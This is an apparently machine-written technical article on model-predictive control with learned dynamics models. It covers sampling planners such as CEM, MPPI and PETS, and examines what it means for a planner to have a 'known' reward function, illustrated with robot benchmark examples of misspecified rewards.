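# Model-predictive control with learned dynamics and a known reward function

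## Planning with a learned model of the environment

Model-predictive control (MPC) chooses actions by simulating them first. A controller tries many sequences of actions on a model of its surroundings, scores each sequence, and carries out only the first action of the best one. It then observes the new situation and searches again. The method comes from control engineering, where engineers traditionally wrote the model as a set of equations. Much recent work on robots instead uses a neural network fitted to recorded experience.

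The controller plans with two functions. The dynamics model, or world model, predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the planner adds these numbers up to score a plan. Researchers often learn the dynamics model from data and assume that the reward function is already known. Either function can be wrong, and the planner will then search just as thoroughly for plans that score well under the wrong function. It therefore matters in practice, as well as in theory, how far the safety of planned behaviour depends on having the reward function and on its being the right one.

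### States, actions and rewards

The standard description of the problem is the Markov decision process. At time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, a set of numbers complete enough to predict what comes next. For a robot, these are typically positions and velocities. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and a transition function $f$ determines the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, or a probability distribution over next states if the environment is random. The reward is $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$. Control engineers call the environment the "plant" and the agent the "controller", and they minimise a cost, which is the negative of the reward.

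The return is the sum of rewards along a sequence, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite when the task has no end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent receives a single reward of 1 at the end of a task. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that reward is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the value of a state under a policy is the return an agent can expect if it follows that policy from there.

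For example, a delivery robot moves one square at a time towards a door. It gets −1 for every step and +10 on arrival, when the task ends. Route A runs straight across a flower bed and takes 6 steps. Route B goes around the bed by moving one square to the side and later back, and takes 8 steps. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), route A returns 10 − 6 = 4 and route B returns 10 − 8 = 2, so a planner that compares the two picks A. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are about 1.2 and −0.9, so the planner still picks A. The reward function has no term for the flower bed, and no other part of the calculation can supply one.

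### The control loop

Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) used a simple version of the loop in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*.

1. The agent acts in the environment, at first at random, and records transitions: a state, an action, and the state that came next.
2. A training procedure fits the dynamics model to these records.
3. The planner takes the current state and generates a batch of candidate action sequences, each $H$ steps long. $H$ is the planning horizon.
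4. It rolls each candidate through the model. The model predicts the state after the first action, this prediction becomes the input for the second action, and so on up to step $H$.
5. It computes the reward at every predicted state and action, and adds up the rewards of each candidate.
6. The agent executes the first action of the candidate with the highest total.
7. It observes the state that actually results, adds the transition to the records and returns to step 3. Every so often it goes back to step 2 and refits the model.

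Steps 3 to 5 approximate the solution of an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \, r(\hat{s}_{t+k}, a_{t+k}), \qquad \hat{s}_t = s_t, \quad \hat{s}_{t+k+1} = \hat{s}_{t+k} + \hat{f}_\theta(\hat{s}_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

The hats mark predictions, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Only the first state in the sum is observed, and the model predicts the rest. The reward function must also score these predicted states, which the robot has not visited and, for most candidate action sequences, never will visit.

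In this formula the network $\hat{f}_\theta$ outputs the change in the state, which the planner adds to the current state. Consecutive states are often so similar that a network trained to output the next state directly can score well by almost copying its input. Training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted and the recorded change. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, point out that velocities are usually about ten times as large as positions, so without a correction the network fits the velocities at the expense of the positions. Dividing each squared difference by that quantity's variance in the data removes the imbalance.

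Returning to step 2 adds training data from the states the planner steers the robot to. Random actions lead to very different states, so a model trained only on random data may have few relevant training examples for the states the planner reaches. Nagabandi and colleagues therefore retrained the network on a mixture of random data and the planner's transitions.

Replanning at every step corrects for some errors in the model, since each search starts from an observed state rather than an old prediction. However, each candidate plan is still a fixed list of actions, chosen without regard to what the agent might learn along the way. Engineers call this open-loop planning. Murphy reproduces a small example of how it can lose reward. An agent makes two moves, each up or down. If it goes down first, it receives 20 whatever it does second. If it goes up first, it reaches one of two states with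 equal probability. In one state, a second move up earns 30 and a move down earns 0, and in the other these rewards are reversed. Every fixed plan that starts with up has an expected reward of 15, so the planner goes down and collects 20. An agent that took into account that it could observe the state before its second move would go up and collect 30 every time. Replanning after the first move does not help, because the planner has already gone down and will receive 20 whatever it does next. This loss arises only when outcomes depend on chance, and MPC is most popular for systems whose dynamics are close to deterministic.

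### Three ways to search

For a neural network model the optimisation problem has no exact solution that a computer could find in reasonable time. Most planners sample instead.

Random shooting is the simplest method. The planner draws $K$ action sequences at random, scores them all and keeps the best. This is easy to run in parallel but scales badly. If the delivery robot has four possible moves at each step and only one sequence of six moves leads straight to the door, a random sequence has a 1 in 4,096 chance of being the right one. For a twelve-move route, the chance is about 1 in 17 million. Nagabandi and colleagues, who used random shooting, expected it to fall short with longer horizons and more complicated actions.

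In the cross-entropy method (CEM), the planner keeps a Gaussian distribution for each action at each step of the plan. It draws a batch of action sequences from these distributions, scores them, and keeps a fixed number of the best, called the "elite" set. It then refits the means and spreads to the elite set and draws again. After a few rounds, the samples concentrate around a good plan, though not necessarily the best one. At the next time step, the planner reuses the previous search by shifting the old means forward one step and starting from them.

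Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, found that the standard cross-entropy method wastes many samples. It draws each action independently of the one before, so in the sampled sequences the robot jitters in place and explores little. Their variant, iCEM, draws actions that vary smoothly over time and carries some of the elite sequences over to the next round and the next time step. It also executes the first action of the best sequence found, whereas the standard method executes the first action of the mean sequence, which is never scored. On a set of simulated robot tasks, these changes cut the number of samples by a factor of 2.7 to 22.

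Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) does not use an elite set. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou, 2015) introduced it for systems in which the control enters the equations of motion linearly. Neural network models do not generally have that form. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (Williams, Drews and colleagues, 2017) gave a new derivation that covers arbitrary dynamics, so the method could be used with learned models.

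The planner perturbs its current plan with random noise to get $N$ candidates $A_1, \dots, A_N$ and computes a return $J_i$ for each. It then gives every candidate a weight,

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(J_i/\lambda)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(J_j/\lambda)},$$

and executes the first action of the weighted average $\sum_i w_i A_i$. The temperature $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weights favour the best-scored candidates. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the single best plan; as it grows, the result approaches a plain average. Suppose that routes A and B, with returns of 4 and 2, are the only two candidates. At $\lambda = 10$ route A gets 55% of the weight, at $\lambda = 1$ it gets 88%, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ it gets practically everything.

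Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, state the same rule as a trade-off. The weights maximise

$$\sum_i w_i J_i - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, \text{uniform}),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the weights have moved from treating all candidates alike. The temperature is thus the price of departing from the proposals. Notation differs between papers, which can trip up a reader: the 2017 paper calls $\lambda$ the "inverse temperature" although a low value sharpens the weights, and other planners multiply the return by the parameter instead of dividing by it.

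CEM and MPPI are similar, but they weight candidate plans differently. CEM gives every elite candidate the same weight, even if their scores differ widely, and ignores the rest. MPPI weights every candidate in the batch according to its score, but the average may be unlike any of the good candidates. For example, averaging a plan that steers left around an obstacle with one that steers right around it gives a plan that drives straight ahead.

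Planning this way requires considerable computation. Williams and colleagues drove a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track using a dynamics model fitted to 30 minutes of human driving. Their controller sampled 1,200 trajectories of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second. This required about 4.8 million model evaluations per second, which they ran in parallel on a graphics processor.

These methods remain in use with much larger models. *When to Refine* (2026) uses CEM to plan with visual world models, which predict future images or compressed versions of them, and chooses the number of refinement rounds at each planning event. *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026) adjusts the MPPI temperature during operation according to how evenly the weights are spread. Both papers adjust how hard the planner optimises, which can be called search strength.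 More samples, more rounds of CEM and a lower MPPI temperature all increase it. Stronger search tends to find plans with higher scores, but these plans are better only to the extent that the model and the reward function are accurate for them.

### Carrying uncertainty through a rollout

A single network returns a prediction for any state and action, even those far from its training data, without indicating how reliable that prediction is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a planner that tracks two kinds of uncertainty.

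Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as a wheel that sometimes slips. Each network in PETS represents it by predicting a mean and a variance for the next state. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate. To represent it, PETS trains an ensemble of five networks to make the same prediction, each on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and may disagree where data are scarce.

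To score a candidate plan, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each to one of the five networks. At every step, a particle's network predicts a distribution for the next state, and the particle moves to a random draw from it. Each particle thus follows one possible future up to the horizon, and the plan's score is the average of their returns. In one version, a particle keeps the same network throughout, because the true dynamics do not change from one step to the next. In the other, it switches to a random network at every step. The first version makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since the spread among particles of the same network is aleatoric and the spread between the averages of different networks is epistemic.

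Suppose the delivery robot has driven a lot on pavement but hardly at all on soil. Four of the five networks predict that it will cross the flower bed normally, with a return of 4. The fifth predicts that its wheels will sink at once and it will stand still for an eight-step horizon, with a return of −8. The average return for route A is then (4 × 4 − 8) / 5 = 1.6, which is below route B's 2, so the robot goes around the flower bed. It avoids the bed because it might get stuck in the soil, since the reward function still gives no weight to the flowers.

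Averaging does not penalize disagreement, though, because one network that greatly overestimates a plan's reward raises the plan's score, just as one that underestimates it lowers the score. Chua and colleagues also warn that the variance a network predicts can take arbitrary values far from its training data, so the spread of the particles is only an estimate.

### How far ahead the planner looks

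The horizon has so far been long enough for the robot to reach the door, but with a horizon of 5 neither route arrives in time. Every plan scores −5 without the +10, including one that drives the robot away from the door. The planner cannot rank them, and random shooting would return whichever candidate came first. The robot would have to move one square closer by chance before any plan scored higher than the rest. A horizon of 7 produces a different distortion, because route A scores its full 4 while route B, still one step short of the door, scores −7. A short horizon therefore favours plans that reach a reward soonest, even without discounting.

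*Information Theoretic Model Predictive Q-Learning* (2020) describes the effect as making the agent "extremely myopic" on tasks where rewards are rare. The usual remedy is to add a terminal value to each candidate's score, which is an estimate $\hat{V}$ of the return after the last imagined state.

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \, r(\hat{s}_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) + \gamma^H \hat{V}(\hat{s}_{t+H})$$

After five steps on route A, the robot is one step from the door, and that position has a value of 10 − 1 = 9. After five steps on route B, it is three steps from the door, and the value is 10 − 3 = 7. The totals are −5 + 9 = 4 for route A and −5 + 7 = 2 for route B, the same as the returns over the full horizon.

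The values here are easy to work out by hand, but an agent generally has to learn them, and errors in the learned values then affect the score of every plan. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) combines MPPI over a short horizon with a learned terminal value, but its method also learns the reward function, so it falls outside the known-reward setting. Lutter and colleagues instead planned more than 50 steps ahead with no terminal value. This takes more computation and relies more on the model's long-range predictions, but the score is then just the reward function applied to predicted states. A learned terminal value summarizes rewards from past training, so it becomes outdated if the reward function changes.

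### Planning and trial and error

Most reinforcement learning does not plan this way. Model-free methods adjust a policy, or an estimate of each action's value, directly from the rewards that follow the agent's actions, without building a dynamics model. They can need a very large number of interactions with the environment, which is expensive on a physical robot. But the trained policy chooses each action quickly, with one pass through a network, whereas MPC has to repeat its search. Some systems fall between these approaches. Dreamer, a series of agents that Murphy describes, learns a world model and then trains a policy on trajectories generated by that model, so the heavy computation happens before the agent has to act.

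A model-free learner needs rewards only for actions it has taken, and the environment can supply them even if nobody knows the reward function. An MPC planner has to score thousands of predicted trajectories before choosing each action, so it needs a reward function it can compute itself.

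## What it means to say the reward function is known

Papers on planning often say that the reward function is known. The word can cover three separate claims:

- The reward is evaluable: the planner can compute it for any imagined state and action.
- The reward is observed: the environment returns a number after each action that the agent actually takes.
- The reward is correct: it ranks outcomes as the people concerned would want.

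A reward can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. The delivery robot's reward function is evaluable, but it is incorrect if people care about the flower bed. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2018), in *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes*, mention recommender systems, where the reward is a user's click. The system observes clicks, but nobody can write down the function that produces them, so a planner cannot compute the reward for a page that no user has seen. Clicks may also fail to reflect what users are glad to have read.

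### What the planning papers assume

Nagabandi and colleagues note that a planner needs either the reward function itself or an estimate of it from samples. They "assume access to the underlying reward function", meaning that their planner can evaluate the function on predicted states. They do not claim that the function is correct. For path following, they wrote a reward that penalises distance from the path and encourages progress along it. They call this only an example, and suggest that users might add penalties for jumping too high or falling down.

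Chua and colleagues make the same assumption in the PETS algorithm. After each action, they record the state, the action and the next state, but not the reward, so the planner never uses a reward from the environment.

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019) compared 11 model-based and 4 model-free algorithms on 18 simulated tasks in *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They assume "an analytic differentiable reward function", which is a stronger condition than being able to compute the reward. Some of the algorithms use the reward's gradient as well as its value, so they rewrote the benchmark rewards to ensure that the gradient exists or the algorithm can approximate it.

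A reward function that a planner can evaluate can still be wrong for the benchmark's own task. *A Simple Decentralized Cross-Entropy Method* (2022) took most of its test environments from this benchmark, with the reward function "exposed to the agent", but it reports that the reward for balancing a pendulum was incorrect and went back to an earlier version. The stated goal is an upright pendulum, but a sine term in the formula that Wang and colleagues print gives the highest score to an angle a few degrees away from vertical. A planner could easily compute this reward and would hold the pendulum at a slant.

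### Why theorists treat an unknown reward as a detail

In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020), Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause assume a known reward function "for ease of notation". They say their results extend to unknown rewards "using standard techniques", and cite Chowdhury and Gopalan.

1. The environment emits a reward after every action, as in the standard loop that *Reward Machines* (2020) describes.
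2. Each emitted number is a fixed function of the state and action, plus noise that averages out to zero. The agent cannot change the function. *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this as a convention: the reward function is part of the environment.
3. Rewards are bounded, typically between 0 and 1, so a rare and enormous reward cannot upset an average. If there are infinitely many states, the reward must also vary smoothly, so that a sample at one state is informative about its neighbours.
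4. The agent needs only the mean reward for each state and action, because it maximises an expected sum.
5. A mean reward is easier to estimate than a distribution over next states, and the same visits provide data for both.

If all five conditions hold, an agent with enough data to learn the dynamics usually has enough to learn the reward as well. A theorist can then leave reward learning out of the proof with little loss of generality.

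The fifth premise is easiest to check when there are finitely many states. On a grid of 100 squares, each combination of square and move has one mean reward but 99 free probabilities for the next square. If the reward is a fixed function of the transition, with no noise, one observation settles it, and *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) calls the estimation "trivial". With noise, the agent has to average. Suppose that there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that we want every policy's value to be accurate to within $\varepsilon$. The discount weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it is enough to know each mean reward to within $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, guarantees this with probability $1-\delta$ after

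$$n_{\text{reward}} = \frac{\ln(2SA/\delta)}{2(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}$$

visits to each state and action. For the transitions, *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) quotes a bound of the order of

$$n_{\text{dynamics}} \approx \frac{\ln(SA/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

The second expression is larger by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ learning the rewards takes roughly a hundredth of the visits, ignoring constants.

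Chowdhury and Gopalan treat the harder case of continuous states and actions. Their agent observes a noisy reward at every step and fits a Gaussian process to these rewards, which is a regression method that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. It fits another to the transitions. Before each episode, one of their algorithms considers all the reward and transition functions that are plausible given the data, and picks the policy that does best under the most favourable combination. They measure its regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. For short episodes, and up to logarithmic factors, the regret after $T$ steps is at most of the order of

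$$(I_R + I_P)\sqrt{T},$$

where $I_R$ and $I_P$ measure how much there is to learn about the reward and the dynamics. An unknown reward adds the term $I_R$. For many smooth functions this term grows very slowly, so the average loss per step still shrinks towards zero.

The extra term from an unknown reward can be large. If the dynamics are linear and the reward is quadratic, with $m$ state dimensions and $n$ action dimensions, the reward contributes $m^2 + n^2$ to the bound and the dynamics contribute $m(m+n)$. For a system with 17 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions, these come to 325 and 391, so not knowing the reward nearly doubles the bound, although it leaves the rate of learning unchanged.

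### When the signal is missing or wrong

This argument applies only to observed rewards, because its first premise fails if the environment emits no reward. Chowdhury and Gopalan's estimate of the reward at any point is a weighted sum of the rewards observed so far. Without observations, the estimate stays at its starting value of zero everywhere, with its original uncertainty, however long the agent runs. More data on the dynamics do not help, because the same dynamics are compatible with different rewards. For example, a perfect record of how plates move around a kitchen is equally compatible with a reward for tidiness or for mess.

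A wrong signal can satisfy every premise. Suppose that the environment emits

$$r_{\text{emitted}}(s,a) = r_{\text{correct}}(s,a) + b(s,a) + \text{noise},$$

where $b$ is a consistent error. Averaging over more visits removes the noise and leaves $b$ untouched. If the delivery robot receives −1 for crossing a square of flowers and the owner would have said −20, then after 10,000 crossings the robot has a very precise estimate of −1. The regret bound does not reveal the problem either, because it compares the agent with the policy that is best for the emitted rewards. A robot that drives over the flowers every day has no regret at all.

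In a simulator, a person has written the code that produces the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021) points out that an environment's designer can choose any reward function of the current state and action. The same code can then emit a reward after each real step and score imagined states for a planner, which makes it easy to shift from one meaning of "known" to another. *On the Benefits of Leveraging Structural Information in Planning* (2023), for example, takes the reward function as known but also has the agent receive a reward with every transition, although an agent with the function doesn't need the samples. A physical kitchen has no such code, so an engineer has to write a reward function or find a source of reward samples and train a predictor on them.

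### What the predicted state has to contain

Even if the reward function is written down, a planner can evaluate it only when the predicted state contains everything the function depends on. The half-cheetah, a standard test for planners, is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. In the version used by Wang and colleagues, its reward is its forward velocity minus 0.1 times the squared size of the action. Its state consists of 17 numbers, which include its forward velocity but not its position along the track. A planner can therefore compute a reward for speed, but it could not compute one for stopping at the ten-metre mark without a separate record of the distance covered. Nagabandi and colleagues' path-following reward depends on position, so their model has to predict it.

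Wang and colleagues altered several environments in ways that bear on this condition. Their full humanoid robot has a state of 376 numbers, which include external forces, and its reward function subtracts a small penalty for impacts. Their "SlimHumanoid" has a state of only 45 numbers, the positions and velocities of its joints. Without the forces, a planner could not compute the impact penalty, and the new reward function leaves it out. The planner can then evaluate the reward, but the reward no longer penalizes hitting the ground hard, which could damage a physical robot.

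No algorithm could solve the original task for the swimmer, a chain of three links, so they moved the velocity sensor from the middle link to the head. The reward formula was still forward velocity minus a tiny penalty for large actions. PETS with the cross-entropy method scored 22 on the original version and 306 on the altered one, and the model-free algorithm PPO went from 38 to 307. These scores are not directly comparable because they measure the speed of different parts of the body, but they do show how much a reward with a fixed formula can depend on where its input is measured.

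Such choices also make it hard to compare algorithms. *MBRL-Lib* (2021), a software library for model-based reinforcement learning, notes that the original PETS code used hand-made input transformations and a given reward function. *MBRL-Lib* instead tested PETS with unmodified observations and a learned reward. On the half-cheetah, this version did consistently worse than MBPO, an algorithm that trains a policy on short imagined trajectories. Restoring the transformations and the given reward improved the result, though not to the level of the original code. The improvement is reported for both changes together, so it is unclear how much came from the reward.

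### The rule that ends an episode

A planner also needs the rule for when an episode ends, because rewards stop at that point. Suppose the delivery robot's door is 15 steps away and the episode also ends if the robot tips over. Driving to the door returns 10 − 15 = −5, while tipping over on the first step returns −1. A planner with the rule would tip the robot over, whereas one without it would subtract another point for every later step and drive to the door. The rule is therefore part of the objective, even when it is in a different part of the program. Designers often counter the incentive to end early by adding a bonus for every step the robot survives. Wang and colleagues add 1 per step for three of their robots, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant".

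Many benchmark environments stop as soon as the robot leaves a permitted range of states, for instance by falling. The team also tested planning without this rule. They ran the cross-entropy method on the true dynamics of these three robots, so that errors in a learned model could not affect the outcome.

| Robot | No early ending | Early ending, planner lacks the rule | Early ending, planner has the rule | Planner has the rule and a horizon of 100 |
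|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 12,115 | 226 | 8,074 | 4,340 |
| Hopper | 3,232 | 257 | 261 | 818 |
| Walker | 7,720 | 255 | 105 | 6,310 |

The rule made a very large difference for the ant. For the hopper and the walker, it had no effect or slightly hurt performance until the planner looked 100 steps ahead. This is probably because these two robots begin to fall well before the episode ends, so a planner with a short horizon predicts the ending too late to avoid it. A longer horizon is also harder to search, which may be why the ant's score dropped. None of the team's methods for handling early endings worked well with learned dynamics.

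Some researchers deal with this by removing early endings. Wang and colleagues provide versions of the tasks that never end early and discourage falls with a penalty for straying from standing height. *imitation* (2022), a library for learning from demonstrations, also switches off early endings in its test environments, and always includes the robot's position in the observation. In *Can we hop in general?* (2024), MBPO struggled on the hopper without early endings, while two other algorithms scored about as well as before.

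The agent can also learn the rule for when an episode ends. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) trains its model to predict, at each step, the probability that the episode ends. Endings are then observed data, and the model can learn to predict them only from episodes that have ended. MBRL-Lib, by contrast, requires the user to supply a termination function, but the reward function is optional if the model learns rewards. In a code example in *MBRL-Lib*, the model learns the hopper's reward from data, but the code imports a hand-written rule for when the hopper has failed. An agent described as learning its reward may therefore still rely on a person's definition of failure.

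### Chess, a half-cheetah and a household robot

Chess comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Its rules determine when a game ends and who has won, and a program can apply them to any imagined position. The state has to include more than the placement of the pieces, because castling rights and draws by repetition depend on earlier moves. A player observes the result at the end of every game. A reward for winning is correct for anyone who only wants to win, but not for a parent who is playing so that a child enjoys the game.

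The half-cheetah's reward can be evaluated because the state includes velocity, and the simulator can return the reward after every step. Episodes do not end early, so no termination rule is needed. Whether the reward is correct depends on what the designer wants. Wang and colleagues describe the goal as running forward as fast as possible with small control inputs. The formula matches that description except that it does not require running, so a half-cheetah that slides along on its back earns as much as one that runs at the same speed with the same effort. When MBRL-Lib's developers used the cross-entropy method to plan on the simulator itself, the half-cheetah's motion ended in a numerical overflow that broke the simulator.

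A household robot that has to clear the dinner table starts with none of the three. Nothing in the room supplies a reward. The owner could press a button to approve or disapprove, which would create an observed reward, but only for things the robot has already done while the owner was watching. The predicted state may include the positions of the plates but not whether the letter under one of them matters. Somebody must also decide whether the job ends when the table is empty or when the dishes are clean. A programmer can still make the reward evaluable by giving the robot +1 for each plate that leaves the table. A planner like Nagabandi and colleagues' requires nothing more, but this reward gives the robot the same score for putting a plate in the bin as for putting it in the dishwasher.

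## What a known reward function contributes

Researchers often assume a reward function that can be evaluated because it simplifies the problem, but the assumption also has practical advantages, even when the reward is incorrect. Engineers can reuse one dynamics model for many goals, the agent can learn from less experience, failures are easier to trace, and people can read and change the objective.

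### Changing the goal without retraining

A dynamics model predicts the result of an action regardless of the agent's goal, whereas a policy or value function is fitted to one reward function. If the goal changes, a model-free agent has to train again, but a planner only has to score its predicted trajectories with the new reward function.

Nagabandi and colleagues trained a dynamics model of a simulated four-legged robot on 700,000 steps of random actions, just under four hours of simulated time, recorded without reference to any navigation task. They then gave the planner a list of waypoints, without retraining the model, and the robot walked along them. The reward function scored only the position of the robot's centre of mass, so the planner had to work out how to move the legs. At every step, it sampled 7,000 action sequences, each reaching 0.3 seconds ahead. A model-free learner needed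 about 5 million steps to walk steadily in a single direction.

The data still had to suit the later tasks. For the swimmer, the team had to start the random runs from the full range of headings so that the data covered enough of the directions a path might take. The choice of reward function mattered too. With the standard benchmark reward, which is mainly for forward speed, the hopper learned to make two or three hops within 10,000 steps and then stopped improving, because a planner with a short horizon gained too little from staying upright. The team's planner also fell short of the final scores of model-free methods on these benchmarks, and the team expected better results from a reward for following a straight line. Changing the goal at run time therefore works best when a short search can make progress on the new reward.

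Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, apply the same idea to an agent that meets one task after another. Neural networks tend to forget old tasks as they learn new ones, but this agent has no policy or value function to forget. It plans with the cross-entropy method, using a single dynamics model for all tasks and a separate reward function supplied for each. It trains only the last layer of the model, with an update that approximates refitting to all the data so far, so new data do not overwrite old knowledge. The agent outperformed others that planned with deep networks and used standard remedies for forgetting. The method requires that the same action in the same state have the same effect in every task, and that someone supply each reward function.

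### Collecting data for any reward

For environments with finitely many states, *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a guarantee that an agent can explore without seeing rewards and still collect data good enough for any reward function it receives later, even one designed by an adversary. The agent then computes a near-optimal policy from the recorded data alone. To collect the data, the algorithm assigns a temporary reward to one state at a time and uses a standard learning method to visit that state as often as possible.

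The guarantee rests on estimating the value of every policy accurately under every reward function. Let $V_r(\pi)$ be the true value of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$, and $\hat{V}_r(\pi)$ the estimate from the data. Suppose that the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$. If $\hat{\pi}$ is the best policy according to the estimates and $\pi^*$ is the best in reality, then

$$V_r(\hat{\pi}) \;\ge\; \hat{V}_r(\hat{\pi}) - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \;\ge\; \hat{V}_r(\pi^*) - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \;\ge\; V_r(\pi^*) - \varepsilon.$$

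The first and last steps use the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step holds because $\hat{\pi}$ has the highest estimate. So the chosen policy loses at most $\varepsilon$. Because rewards are bounded, states that no policy is likely to reach add little to any return, and the agent can ignore them. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* replaced the state-by-state procedure with an algorithm that reduces the estimation error directly and needs fewer episodes.

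Preparing for every possible reward takes more data than preparing for a limited set. According to the bounds listed in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the number of episodes grows roughly as $S^2A$ for an arbitrary later reward and as $SA\log N$ for a reward from a list of $N$ functions, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. With 100 states and 1,000 candidate rewards, the factor multiplying $SA$ is 100 in the first case and about 7 in the second, ignoring the other terms in the bounds.

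*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the approach to some environments with too many states to list, by sending the agent to states where its estimates are uncertain. The guarantee does not cover the random actions of Nagabandi and colleagues' robots or the neural networks fitted to them. It holds even if the later reward is incorrect.

### Learning from less data

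PETS, the planner with five networks and 20 particles, is a well-known example of a data-efficient planner. Chua and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, two tasks with a seven-jointed arm, and running with the half-cheetah. On each task, it matched the final performance of PPO, a model-free algorithm, in fewer than 100 trials. On the half-cheetah, it needed 125 times fewer samples than PPO and 8 times fewer than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a more efficient model-free method. The learning curves show the best reward so far, averaged over ten runs, so they cannot fall when a later trial goes badly.

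PETS had the reward function and PPO and SAC did not, but the methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much knowing the reward helped PETS learn from less data. The dynamics model clearly mattered, because PETS performed much worse with the same reward function when a single network that ignored uncertainty replaced the ensemble. Isolating the effect of knowing the reward requires experiments that compare the true reward with a learned one.

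These results date from 2018, and later systems have moved away from the PETS design in two directions. Dreamer and TD-MPC2, the successor to the 2022 method that combines MPPI with a learned terminal value, learn to predict rewards along with the dynamics. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, leave rewards out of training altogether, objecting that reward prediction ties the world model to the task it was trained on. They also trained DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 without rewards and planned with the resulting models. TD-MPC2 failed every trial on the four tasks with a measured success rate, because it relies on rewards to learn a useful representation of the camera image. DreamerV3 succeeded in every trial of two navigation tasks but in only 30% of trials of a block-pushing task.

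### Tracing a failure to its cause

If the delivery robot behaves badly, an engineer can apply the same reward function to the trajectory it predicted and to the one it followed.

- If the planner predicted a return of 4 and the robot collected −8, the dynamics model is the likely culprit.
- If the two returns agree but a search with more samples finds a better-scoring plan that also works in practice, the original search was too weak.
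- If the robot does better only when it plans further ahead, the horizon was too short.
- If the returns agree, no change to the search or the horizon helps, and the owner is still unhappy, the reward function is probably wrong.

The first of these checks is harder to interpret with a learned reward, because the reward model may be less accurate on predicted states than on real ones.

Several experiments have separated these causes by holding the reward fixed. Chua and colleagues varied the model and how it carried uncertainty forward, and found that the choice of model mattered more. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues changed only the search method on a task of pushing a T-shaped block into a target position. The cross-entropy method succeeded in 96% of trials, the gradient-based optimiser Adam in 84%, and plain gradient descent in 26%. Because the model and objective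 stayed the same, most of plain gradient descent's failures were due to the search.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, traced a simulated arm's failures to pick up and move a cube to the world model. In failed episodes, the arm missed the cube, but the model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A better search could not have fixed this error. They used the planner to collect more episodes, retrained the model on them, and then retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another.

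The causes can also interact. In Nagabandi and colleagues' tests, a very short horizon hurt performance, but the half-cheetah also did worse when the horizon was too long. Over a 100-step prediction, the model's estimate of the robot's position drifted from its true position. Lengthening the horizon to fix short-sighted planning may therefore expose model errors that did not matter before.

### Reading and editing the objective

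A written reward function can be short enough to check by hand. Nagabandi and colleagues' path-following reward has two terms:

$$R = \sum_t \big[-\alpha\, d_t + \beta\,(p_t - p_{t-1})\big]$$

Here $d_t$ is the robot's distance from the path, $p_t$ is its progress along the path, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. On a straight stretch, the progress terms add up to the total distance gained, while the penalty for straying applies again at every step. If both weights are 1, the penalty for staying 10 centimetres off the path for 15 steps cancels the reward for 1.5 metres of progress. A user who finds this penalty too strict can lower $\alpha$, and the next search will use the new value.

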